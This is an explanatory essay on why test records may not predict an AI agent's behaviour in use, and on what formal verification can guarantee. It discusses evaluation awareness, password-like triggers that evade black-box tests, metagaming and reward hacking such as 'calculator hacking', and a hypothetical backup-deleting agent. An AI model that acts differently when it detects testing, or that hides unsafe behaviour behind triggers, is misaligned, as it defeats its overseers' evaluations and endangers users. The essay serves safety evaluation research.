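Estimating an agent's risk from a clean test record assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose the backup agent deletes backups only on servers whose names don't begin with "test", and the developer named its practice servers test-1, test-2 and so on. The agent would pass every test, whether the developer ran 10,000 or ten million, and customers would learn nothing from its record about the risk to their own servers.

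This is an example of evaluation awareness, which means that a model's behaviour depends on cues that it is being tested. The term doesn't imply that the model understands what a test is or means to deceive anyone. A response learned by accident in training would make the test record just as misleading.

### Two agents that pass the same tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the problem as a theorem. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action a, depending on the exchange so far, h, and on any cue z about whether this is a test. In symbols it is π(a | h, z). The theorem assumes that:

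1. the tester sees only the agent's behaviour, and only in a finite set of exchanges;
2. the possible policies include some that respond to z;
3. two of the possible policies, π and π′, agree in every exchange that the tests can produce but differ in some other exchange.

It concludes that no such test can tell π from π′. For the proof, take any exchange that could occur in a test, with inputs o₁, o₂, … from the tester and actions a₁, a₂, … from the agent. If hᵢ₋₁ is the exchange before step i, the probability of the whole exchange is

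∫ P(z | test) ∏ P(oᵢ | hᵢ₋₁) π(aᵢ | hᵢ₋₁, oᵢ, z) dz.

The first two factors depend only on the tests. By the third assumption, replacing π with π′ leaves the last factor unchanged at every step. Both agents therefore produce any given set of results with the same probability, so more tests of the same kind can't distinguish them.

One objection is that the third assumption is nearly the conclusion, since tests can't separate two policies that agree in every test. The proof doesn't need the cue, and it works equally well for an agent that has never met a certain kind of task. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional, not as a universal impossibility, so what matters is whether real models can satisfy the assumptions.

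A simulation shows how large the gap between tests and use could be. Agents had to cross a grid containing deadly lava, which always had guardrails beside it in the tests but only half the time in use. One agent avoided the lava regardless, while another took a risky shortcut when there were few guardrails. Over 100,000 runs in test conditions, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

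Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one response when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and another when told that it was in ordinary use. Both responses were harmless. The model gave the intended response to every new request in both conditions. When Santos-Grueiro reworded these statements, the model did so in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. It gave neither response in two thirds of the cases, and 959 of the remaining 960 responses were the one meant for evaluations. A careful tester might therefore have noticed something odd, but would almost never have seen the response meant for ordinary use.

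The experiment shows that someone who wants a model like this can make one with ordinary training methods. Santos-Grueiro takes it as evidence that training has no reliable tendency to avoid such policies. The result doesn't establish this, because the training explicitly rewarded the switch, and so the experiment doesn't show how often a switch like this appears by accident.

### When the tests might catch the difference

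Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, meets the objection about circularity in part, by letting the tests sometimes reveal the difference. Two agents behave identically except on certain trigger tasks, where one of them is unsafe. Triggers make up at most a share ε of the test tasks and at least a share δ of the tasks in use. L is the extra risk that the unsafe agent poses on a trigger. Whatever method the developer uses to estimate the risk in use from m random tests, its average error for at least one of the two agents is no less than

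(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The factor (1 − ε)ᵐ is the chance that no trigger appears in the tests. When none appears, the two agents produce identical results, so an estimate based on those results can't be right for both.

Suppose triggers appear in one in 100,000 test tasks but one in 100 customer tasks, and the unsafe agent deletes a backup whenever it meets one. Over a million customer tasks, the safe agent will delete nothing and the unsafe agent will delete about 10,000 backups. There is a 90% chance that 10,000 tests contain no trigger, and the formula gives an average error of at least 2,260 deletions for one of the agents. The difference between test and customer tasks could have an innocent cause. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow but belongs to someone who lives where it snows.

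About 300,000 random tests would give the developer a 95% chance of meeting a trigger. But a trigger can work like a password. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Srivastava constructs a model that is unsafe on every task in use, yet no efficient tester without the secret can do more than negligibly better than guessing at telling it from a safe model. The construction fails if the tester can run the model's own check for the password, which is one reason for testers to want access to more than the model's outputs.

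### How much can a cue change behaviour?

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on the gap between tests and use. Let V be the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any action or set of actions. Let I be the information, in units called nats, that the available cues carry about which setting the agent is in. If the two settings are equally likely, I ranges from 0, when the cues are useless, to about 0.69, when they settle the matter. Then

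V ≤ √(2I).

The setting can affect the agent's action only through the cues, so the action carries at most I nats of information about the setting. That information equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of distance between two sets of probabilities, between the agent's actions in tests and in use. Pinsker's inequality implies that this divergence is at least V²/2. So V²/2 ≤ I, which rearranges to the bound.

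If I is 0.005 nats, V can be as large as √0.01, or 0.1, so an agent that never deletes a backup in tests could delete one on 10% of tasks in use. A cue carries about that much information if it lets the agent guess the setting correctly 55% of the time, so even a poor cue permits a serious change in behaviour. The bound keeps V to one in 10,000 only if I is at most 5 × 10⁻⁹ nats, which means the agent can guess correctly about 50.005% of the time.

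The bound limits how much behaviour could change, but behaviour may not change at all. It stops being informative when I reaches 0.5, because a difference in probability can't exceed 1 anyway. The cues include everything the agent can observe, including the tasks themselves, so an ordinary difference between test tasks and customers' tasks counts towards I.

To turn the bound into a guarantee, a developer would have to show that I is small. This is hard because a guarantee needs an upper limit on I, and experiments usually establish a lower one. A detector that separates tests from real use proves that the cues carry at least a certain amount of information, but a detector's failure doesn't prove that they carry little, because a better detector might succeed.

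### Can current models recognise a test?

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. For each model, they used a fifth of the transcripts to find the set of questions that worked best. A transcript's score was the share of answers that classed it as a test.

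Each model's result is its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROCs ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested did best. An earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues in 2025 found AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents, but it used different transcripts and questions.

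Differences in method can distort such comparisons. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in scores for real conversations depended on which model had written the replies. Every model rated Claude Opus 4.5's replies as the most like real use. A set of questions chosen for one model could understate another model's ability by up to 0.08. The range from 0.76 to 0.89 allows for this understatement, but not for the effect of which model wrote the replies.

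These figures show how well models can recognise a test when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, assuming that it answers honestly, but they didn't test that assumption. A model may also recognise a test without acting differently because of it.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured both prompted and unprompted recognition of tests in GPT-5.2. For prompted recognition, they had separate copies of the model read each transcript and judge whether it was a test. For unprompted recognition, they searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how its work will be overseen or scored.

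| Source of transcripts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a set of coding tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The detector relied largely on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. It correctly identified even the least recognisable group of tests 98.89% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5.38%. Assuming equal numbers of transcripts from tests and real use, these rates mean that the transcripts carried at least 0.56 nats of information about which source they came from. At that level, Santos-Grueiro's bound permits any change in behaviour. But the detector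 saw whole transcripts, and an agent partway through a task would have less evidence.

Anthropic likewise reports that its model Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being evaluated significantly more than earlier models did. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions may underestimate how often this happens. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) states that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models.

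### Tests built from real conversations

If artificial tests are easy for a model to recognise, a developer can use real tasks instead. OpenAI researchers proposed a way to do this in December 2025, and Williams and colleagues have since compared its forecasts with what happened after release. The researchers take a real conversation with an older model, with identifying details removed, and cut it off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply, and a grading model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Once the new model is in use, the same grader measures how often each kind actually occurs.

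The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. In 13 cases, the rate changed by at least half and the researchers could compare the method with OpenAI's existing collection of difficult prompts. The method predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these cases, compared with seven for the prompts.

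For GPT-5.4, the researchers set out to show that simulation would forecast rates more accurately than assuming they stayed the same as the previous model's. Simulation was closer in only 11 of 20 categories and no better on average. Rates changed by at least half in 11 categories, and simulation was closer in eight of those. It therefore seems most useful when a new model behaves differently from the previous one, which is also when a developer most needs a forecast. The researchers finalised these forecasts before looking at the results, but they had updated the method after GPT-5.4's release.

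The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software. They estimated that without these differences, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

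Simulation also made the tests much harder to recognise. GPT-5.2 judged 5.12% of simulated conversations to be tests, almost the same share as of real ones. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that I is small enough to cap V at one in 10,000. The detector looked for signs of a test, and the simulated conversations might differ from real ones in some other way that affects the model.

Li and colleagues found one such difference. They had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of real conversations, and the identity of the original model still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in scores. A new model might therefore behave differently when it continues a conversation that another model began. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models, as OpenAI did.

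A realistic test of the backup agent needs servers that react to its commands, but a developer can't run an untested agent on customers' servers. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, another model picked the imitation as the real one 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Without these aids, it picked the imitation 11.6% of the time.

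Williams and colleagues acknowledge that realistic tests don't remove the limits on sample size. Users may also give a more capable model kinds of work that older conversations don't contain.

### Looking inside the model

Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers only behavioural evidence. Two agents that act alike in every test may still differ in their internal activity, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. A probe is a small program trained to read a fact from those numbers. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built simple probes that could detect whether Llama-3.3-70B was processing a test.

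In principle, a probe can also estimate how often an agent meets a trigger. Srivastava gives a correction for the probe's errors. Suppose it detects 90% of triggers and gives a false alarm on 5% of other tasks. If it flags 5.85% of customers' tasks, the estimated share of triggers is

(0.0585 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 1%.

Most of the flags are false alarms, so the estimate is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If that rate is really 5.5%, the same calculation gives only 0.4%. To measure the rate, the developer needs examples already known to be triggers or non-triggers, which nobody has if the trigger is secret. The calculation also needs a sample of customers' tasks, which may not exist before release.

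Researchers can also suppress the internal activity associated with tests and see whether the model behaves worse. Li and colleagues report that several teams have changed safety-related behaviour in this way. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes one such experiment. The suppression made the model cooperate more with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking, and the altered model still misbehaved less than two earlier, unaltered Claude models. If the summary is accurate, awareness of tests had improved some of the model's scores but did not account for all of its good behaviour.

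A developer might try to train away a model's awareness that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, trained two open models so that probes could detect less information about the setting in their internal activity. In three artificial cases, this reduced misbehaviour that depended on the setting, with no measurable loss of usefulness. But sometimes the misbehaviour fell while the information remained detectable, and sometimes stronger training temporarily brought the misbehaviour back. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method makes such behaviour harder to sustain but can't guarantee its absence. Even when a probe finds no information about the setting, a better probe might.

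### Predicting an agent to its face

A forecast can also affect what it predicts. An agent that searches the web or reads a company's files may come across a report about its own expected behaviour.

Suppose an agent always does the opposite of what it is told it will do. If someone tells it that it will keep a backup, for example, it deletes the backup. Any definite forecast announced to this agent is false. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in 1965, in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, that keeping the forecast secret doesn't help. The agent could have the same data, scientific laws and computing power as the forecaster, so it could work out the forecast for itself and do the opposite.

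David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven's argument wrongly assumes both sides can have enough time to finish their calculations. The forecaster and the agent each have to work through the other's calculation, which includes a copy of their own. If each needs an hour more than the other spends, they can't both finish. The secret forecast can be right if the forecaster has more time, but the agent can escape prediction if it has more.

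The reply works for secret forecasts but not for announced ones, because an agent that is told the forecast can defy it without having to calculate it. Computability theory uses a similar trick, with a program that does the opposite of what its checker predicts. But a contrary agent can defy a forecast only if it has a choice. If the server rejects all deletion commands, the developer can tell the agent that it will delete nothing, and the forecast will still come true.

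### When announcing a probability changes it

Probabilities are harder to defy than definite forecasts. Let f(p) be the chance that the agent deletes a backup after someone announces that the chance is p. The announcement is self-consistent if f(p) = p. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about economic forecasts, and Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, showed that a self-consistent forecast exists under fairly mild conditions. For a single probability, it is enough that f is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps. Because f(p) lies between 0 and 1, the difference f(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1, so it must equal zero for some p. For several quantities at once, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

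This result does not apply to the contrary agent if its response is discontinuous. If it always deletes a backup when p is below 50% and never does otherwise, f jumps from 1 to 0 at 50%, and no announced p matches the resulting probability of deletion. The table shows two agents that respond more gradually.

| Announced chance of deletion | Actual chance if f(p) = 1 − p | Actual chance if f(p) = p |
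|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

For the first agent, p = 1 − p only when p = 0.5, so 50% is the only announced forecast that comes true. That forecast is perfectly accurate but does not protect the backups. Announcing 100% is safest because it reduces the actual probability to 0, which also makes the forecast as inaccurate as possible.

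The second agent makes every forecast come true. A forecaster could announce any probability and be perfectly calibrated in the long run, without knowing anything about the agent beforehand. If she announces probability p, her expected Brier score is p(1 − p), which is 0 for both 0% and 100%. One of those two forecasts saves every backup and the other destroys them all, so choosing a forecast for this agent means deciding what should happen.

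The reaction usually comes from people. If a developer announces a 2% risk, customers may add a second check, which lowers the risk. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues, studies what happens when a forecaster keeps updating on data that earlier forecasts have changed. They call a prediction rule performatively stable if it is the best rule for the data it produces. It is performatively optimal if no other rule would have a lower average loss, counting each rule's effect on the data. A rule can be stable without being optimal. For the second agent in the table, every constant forecast is stable, but under the Brier score only 0% and 100% are optimal.

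Repeated updating provably converges to a stable rule if the loss is sufficiently well behaved and the data don't respond too strongly to the forecasts. For a single probability scored with the Brier score, it converges if a one-point change in the forecast always moves the true chance by less than some fixed fraction of a point. Suppose the true chance is 2% minus half the forecast, or zero if that is negative. Starting from 2%, the forecasts go to 1%, 1.5%, 1.25% and so on, and settle at about 1.33%. If the true chance is instead 100% minus the forecast, the response is too strong, and a forecaster who starts at 10% goes to 90%, then back to 10%, and never settles.

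Customers therefore need to know how often the agent will delete backups after they have read the forecast. It isn't enough for the developer to know the rate from before the forecast, because the risk may rise if customers see a low forecast and become less careful.

### Training on text that predicts misbehaviour

Language models learn from text, some of which predicts that AI systems will behave badly. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such text can make models more likely to behave badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying how much of the text discussed AI systems behaving well or badly. More invented documents about misbehaving AI led to notably more misaligned behaviour. More documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training to make the models useful and safe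 weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

The models in this experiment resemble the second agent in the table more than the first, because their behaviour moved towards the description. The comparison is loose, since the documents described AI systems in general and gave no probability for a particular model. The models were also small, and the size of the effect may differ in larger ones. But a developer's published forecast could easily end up in the text used to train the next version of the agent, and so affect how that version behaves.

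## What does a formal proof about an AI system guarantee?

A proof can cover every input in a stated range, including triggers that nobody has thought of, while a test record covers only the tasks in it. An agent may also behave differently once it is in use. Some proofs are about the effects of a whole system on the world. Others are about the network alone, and these are easier to understand on a very small network.

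### Bounding a network's output

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of numbers from earlier units and applies a fixed function to the result. A common function is ReLU(x), which equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise.

The network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always outputs 0, but a verifier that uses interval bounds can fail to prove even that y never exceeds 0.5. If x lies between 0 and 1, the verifier calculates that each ReLU(x) also lies between 0 and 1, then combines the two ranges to conclude that y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. This range is correct but too wide to prove the claim, because the verifier bounds each term separately and ignores that both depend on the same x.

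Halving the input range solves the problem:

| Range of x | Range of each term | Range of y | Proves y ≤ 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | No |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | Yes |

Every x is in one of the two halves, so the claim holds for all of them. But splitting the range can take a lot of computation. To prove y ≤ 0.001 we would need 1,000 pieces, and no finite number of pieces would prove y ≤ 0. With 30 inputs, halving each range once gives about a billion pieces.

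Better verifiers keep track of how each unit depends on the input. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1. Over this range, ReLU(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2 and never below the line αx, for any α from 0 to 1. Using the upper line for the first term and the lower line for the second gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx.

If α = 0, the right-hand side can reach 1. If α = 1/2, the x cancels and leaves y ≤ 1/2, so a good choice of α proves the claim over twice the range without splitting.

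A verifier can also split the problem into cases by the state of a unit. If x is negative, both terms are 0, and if x is at least 0, both terms equal x. Either way y = 0, so checking the two cases gives the exact answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines these two ideas. It tunes the lines to get the tightest bounds it can, then splits where the bounds are still too loose.

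### Why exact verification is NP-hard

If each of n units could be in either of two states, there may be 2ⁿ cases to check, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a network with 300 ReLU units. Good bounds eliminate most cases in practice, but probably no method can do this for every network, because a fast and exact verifier could also quickly solve 3-SAT, a famously hard problem.

A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", where each letter is true or false. The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. To turn it into a question about a network, write 1 for true and 0 for false, and give each clause one ReLU unit. For this clause the unit is

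ReLU(b − a − c),

which equals 1 when the clause is false (a = 0, b = 1, c = 0) and 0 otherwise. The sum of these units is 0 exactly when every clause is true.

The network's inputs can also be fractions, so we need a second sum to rule those out. For each letter, add

ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1),

which equals a or 1 − a, whichever is smaller. It is 0 only when a is 0 or 1. The safety claim "no input makes both sums zero" is then true exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

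The network needs only one unit per clause and two per letter, so the translation is quick. A fast, exact verification method could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and through it every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has found a method that does this, and most experts believe none exists.

This limit applies to the worst case. The competition included 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools got all 100 right. The limit also applies only to speed, because a verifier for ReLU networks can always finish given enough time, which is not true of verifiers for programs in general.

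### What did the 2026 competition verify?

The main track had 3,373 queries about 467 networks. Each query gave a range of inputs, a condition on the output and a time limit. α,β-CROWN proved that the condition held in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. It left about 200 undecided, and the organisers penalised it once for an incorrect answer or an invalid counterexample. Its results on four sets of queries show the range:

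| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice follows set rules over a range of flight conditions | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence filter for chatbots | 4,000 | Similar sentences get the same label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives a tiny change to every pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |
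| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives small changes to some or all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifiers have improved greatly on the aircraft queries. When researchers first posed them, some took days and some never finished, but three tools now answer all 186 within 116 seconds each. The table also shows that difficulty depends on the type of network as well as its size. Transformers, the type behind most language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The two in the competition had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of ordinary images correctly, yet the winning tool failed to settle over a third of the queries about them.

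Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it may become less accurate. In one set of image classifiers trained this way, the best network for small pixel changes labelled 83.5% of images correctly, and verifiers could certify 66% of them. When the permitted changes were four times as large, similar networks labelled about 57% correctly, and verifiers could certify about 35%.

A result counted as "proved" may be wrong, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported that it had proved all 200 queries about the vision transformers, 77 more than the winner. Those results may be correct, but the team that proposed the queries had removed most of those with known counterexamples and warned that the set might not expose an unsound verifier. ACT also had ten penalised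 results on other queries. The organisers eventually want to require a certificate with each proof, so that a separate program can check it.

Certificates would also make it less important who wrote the verifier. Vibecheck, the tool in second place, had no penalised results, and its developers built it in two months using the coding agent Claude Code. A company might reasonably hesitate to trust such a program, but it could trust the program's proof after checking the certificate.

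Even a correct proof can fail to match what the computer does, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while real networks run with rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues set fixed software versions for checking counterexamples, because rounding can decide whether an input very close to the limit counts as a violation.

### How far is this from a frontier language model?

Developers often keep the sizes of their best models secret, but Kimi K2, an open language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer.

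Choosing which property to prove is at least as big a problem. A small change to every pixel leaves a picture looking the same, so it makes sense to require a classifier to give it the same label. An instruction to a coding agent has no equally natural set of similar inputs. "Free up some space" and "remove old snapshots" may mean the same thing to a customer even though they share no words.

The sentence filter shows how researchers have tried to get around this. They used a language model to turn a sentence and many rewordings of it each into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the lists. A proof shows that a small network gives the right label to every point in the box. The proof doesn't cover a customer's new rewording if it falls outside the box, and it doesn't cover the much larger language model that produced the numbers.

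A language model has too many possible inputs to check each one separately. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which are words or parts of words. That allows about 4 × 10³⁷ different inputs of just eight tokens, and a coding agent's input can be many thousands of tokens long. The agent's output also becomes part of its later input, so a proof would have to cover the agent's behaviour over a whole task.

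### Bounds and estimates from a network's internals

Some researchers hope to shorten such proofs by first understanding how the network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues, tested this on small transformers that pick the largest number from a short list. Running such a network on every possible list proves its accuracy exactly, but the computation required grows rapidly with the length of the list. The researchers used what they had learned about the network's mechanism to write much shorter proofs, which gave weaker bounds on its accuracy. Better understanding gave tighter bounds, but small errors that their explanation didn't account for tended to accumulate.

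*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related approach to the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Before a language model processes a text, it turns each token into a list of numbers. The paper tests whether the predicted next token stays the same when those numbers change by up to a small amount ε. It estimates how the output responds to the change and multiplies the estimated error by a safety factor. With ε = 0.002 and a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54% of 50 sample texts, but some of its certificates at that factor were wrong. A factor of 2 removed all the known errors but reduced the share to 40%.

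The method therefore relies on a number supported by testing. With the larger factor, the paper reports no errors among the 50 GPT-2 texts at three values of ε. If the texts were a random sample, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of texts with a wrong certificate would still be about 6%. The search could also have missed errors. These results are useful evidence about the model, but they don't meet the standard of a sound verifier.

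A different aim is to estimate how often a rare output occurs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested methods for estimating probabilities too small to measure by random sampling. Some methods fitted a distribution to the numbers inside a small transformer and extrapolated the distribution's tail. Others searched for inputs that made the rare output more likely and corrected for the search, as in importance sampling. Both kinds did better than plain sampling, and the search methods did best. Neither kind limits how large its error can be, so the results are estimates rather than bounds.

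Even a sound bound may be vacuous. Suppose someone proves that each command has at most a one in 10,000 chance of deleting a backup. Adding these chances over 20,000 commands gives a bound of 2 on the probability that any backup is deleted, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1. Bounds on deep networks can also become too loose to be useful. If each of GPT-2's 12 layers doubled the uncertainty in its input, an initial uncertainty of 0.002 would grow to about 8. If the scores of the two most likely tokens differed by only 3, the bound would allow either to have the higher score.

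### From the network to the world

Suppose we could prove that an agent always produces a particular command. Whether the backups survive would still depend on how the storage service responds to it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to include the surroundings in the proof. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its environment. For the backup agent, it would list the volumes, backups, tokens and commands, and state what each command does.
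- The specification covers those effects, for example by requiring that every backup on a list remain restorable.
- The verifier produces a proof or a probability bound relative to the world model.

The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where possible it should over-approximate, that is, allow for more outcomes than can really occur. If the documentation doesn't say what happens to the backups on a deleted volume, the model should include both the case where they survive and the case where they are lost. A proof that covers both cases holds whichever is true. The drawback is that the agent is not allowed to delete a volume with backups on it, even if doing so would be harmless.

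Dalrymple and colleagues accept guarantees of different strengths. The strongest is a proof that the system meets the specification for all inputs, given the world model. The next strongest is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. The weakest is an estimate of such a bound that converges to the right value as computing time increases. They include it for cases where nobody can find a proof or define the harm formally. The estimate might be too low, since the calculation has to stop at some point.

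A probability bound can have a certificate too, in the form of a number V assigned to every state of the world model. V is never negative, and it is at least 1 once a backup has been deleted. If no possible step increases the expected value of V, the chance of ever losing a backup is at most the starting value of V. This is because, if each history is stopped at its first deletion, the expected value of V is still no greater than its starting value. V is at least 1 in every history that contains a deletion, so the total probability of those histories can't exceed the starting value.

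For example, suppose the server allows at most 1,000 risky commands, and each has at most a one-in-a-million chance of deleting a backup. Let V be the number of risky commands left divided by a million until a backup is deleted, and 1 from then on. Each risky command lowers V by a millionth, but the chance of a deletion raises V's expected value by at most a millionth. V's expected value therefore never rises, so the chance of deleting a backup is at most V's starting value, 0.001.

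Finding a suitable V may take a lot of work, but checking one requires only the rule for a single step. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann therefore wants AI systems to search for certificates and a small trusted program to check them. The people responsible can then concentrate on the assumptions, such as the one-in-a-million figure in this example.

### What if the world model is wrong?

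Let H be the event that the agent causes harm, and M the event that the world model is right. By the usual rules of probability,

P(H) = P(H given M) × P(M) + P(H given not M) × P(not M).

Neither P(M) nor P(H given not M) can exceed 1, so

P(H) ≤ P(H given M) + P(not M).

Suppose a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a billion if the model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong. The limit on the overall risk is then 0.000000001 + 0.01, or about 1%. Making the proven limit a thousand times smaller would hardly change the total.

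The true risk may be much lower, because many errors in a model do no damage. If only one wrong model in 100 led to the loss of a backup, the risk would be about one in 10,000, but the developer would need evidence for that ratio. The developer would also have to add the risk from each of the other ways the proof might fail, for example if the specification leaves out a kind of damage or the verifier contains a bug.

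Once a proof is strong, further effort is better spent on the world model. Over-approximation helps because a model is more likely to allow for what really happens than to describe it exactly. Testing also helps. By the 3/n rule, if about 3 million independent operations all match the model, that would support a mismatch rate below one in a million. A storage service can carry out 3 million test operations far more quickly than an agent can complete 3 million tasks.

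Ammann also proposes checking, while a system is running, whether its observations fit the model. This works well if an error in the model first shows up harmlessly, such as in an unexpected sensor reading. It is less useful for backups, because the first sign that the model is wrong might be a missing backup.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that strong guarantees about the physical world will not be achievable for the foreseeable future. A proof is about symbols and rules, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a verifier could use. Even with such rules, the starting conditions could rarely be measured accurately enough. He adds that anyone can recheck a proof about a program, but a proof about a physical system is hard to pass on because someone has to keep inspecting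 the system to know that the proof still describes it.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic and develops software-testing tools, made a related objection in a 2024 talk, *Formal Verification Is Overrated*. He argued that the hardest parts are modelling the real world and specifying the problem, so better methods of proof wouldn't remove the main obstacle.

Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 framework, answered both critics in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She accepts that every guarantee is relative to a world model, but argues that a cautious model of a limited domain can be good enough, as it often is in engineering. A verifier can also check the actions a huge neural network proposes, so the approach doesn't require proofs about the network itself.

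The history of bridge building gives this reply some support. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade, although engineers never had a complete description of every bridge. But 0.4% is still far higher than one in a billion. And unlike a bridge, an AI system that searches through thousands of plans may pick one precisely because the model wrongly rates it as good, so the model can be less accurate on the plans the system chooses than on typical plans.

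The disagreement therefore depends a good deal on the kind of system. Ammann's reply seems strong for a storage service with a few dozen commands. It is much weaker for the paper's example of an AI that never takes an action that might plausibly harm a person, because a proof of that would need a model of people and society as well as machines. In her 2026 plan, Ammann also treats part of Dickson's objection about passing on proofs as an open problem, because whoever receives a proof needs good reason to believe it applies to the system they have.

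### A narrow proof about a permission

By restricting what an agent can do, a developer can make the world model small enough to check. Let D be the set of operations that can destroy a backup, including deletion of the volume that holds it. A verifier can then work out A, the set of operations the agent could ever carry out:

1. Start with the operations that the agent's own tokens allow.
2. Add the operations allowed by any token or permission that the agent could obtain by using those already in A.
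3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.
4. Approve the system if A and D have no operation in common.

The procedure always ends if the system has a fixed list of operations and permissions. The proof that it is sound takes the agent's operations in order. The first operation must be in A. If all the operations so far are in A, step 2 has already counted every permission the agent could have obtained, so the next operation is in A too. The agent can therefore never carry out an operation in D.

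The verifier treats the agent as if it might send any commands in any order. This covers everything any model could do, including one that can tell when it is being tested, and avoids the NP-hard problem of checking the neural network itself.

This verifier would have rejected PocketOS's system if the world model had included the forgotten token that the agent found, because that token puts volume deletion in both A and D. The proof reduces a question about the agent's behaviour to a question about an inventory, which is easier to answer, but people can still get it wrong.

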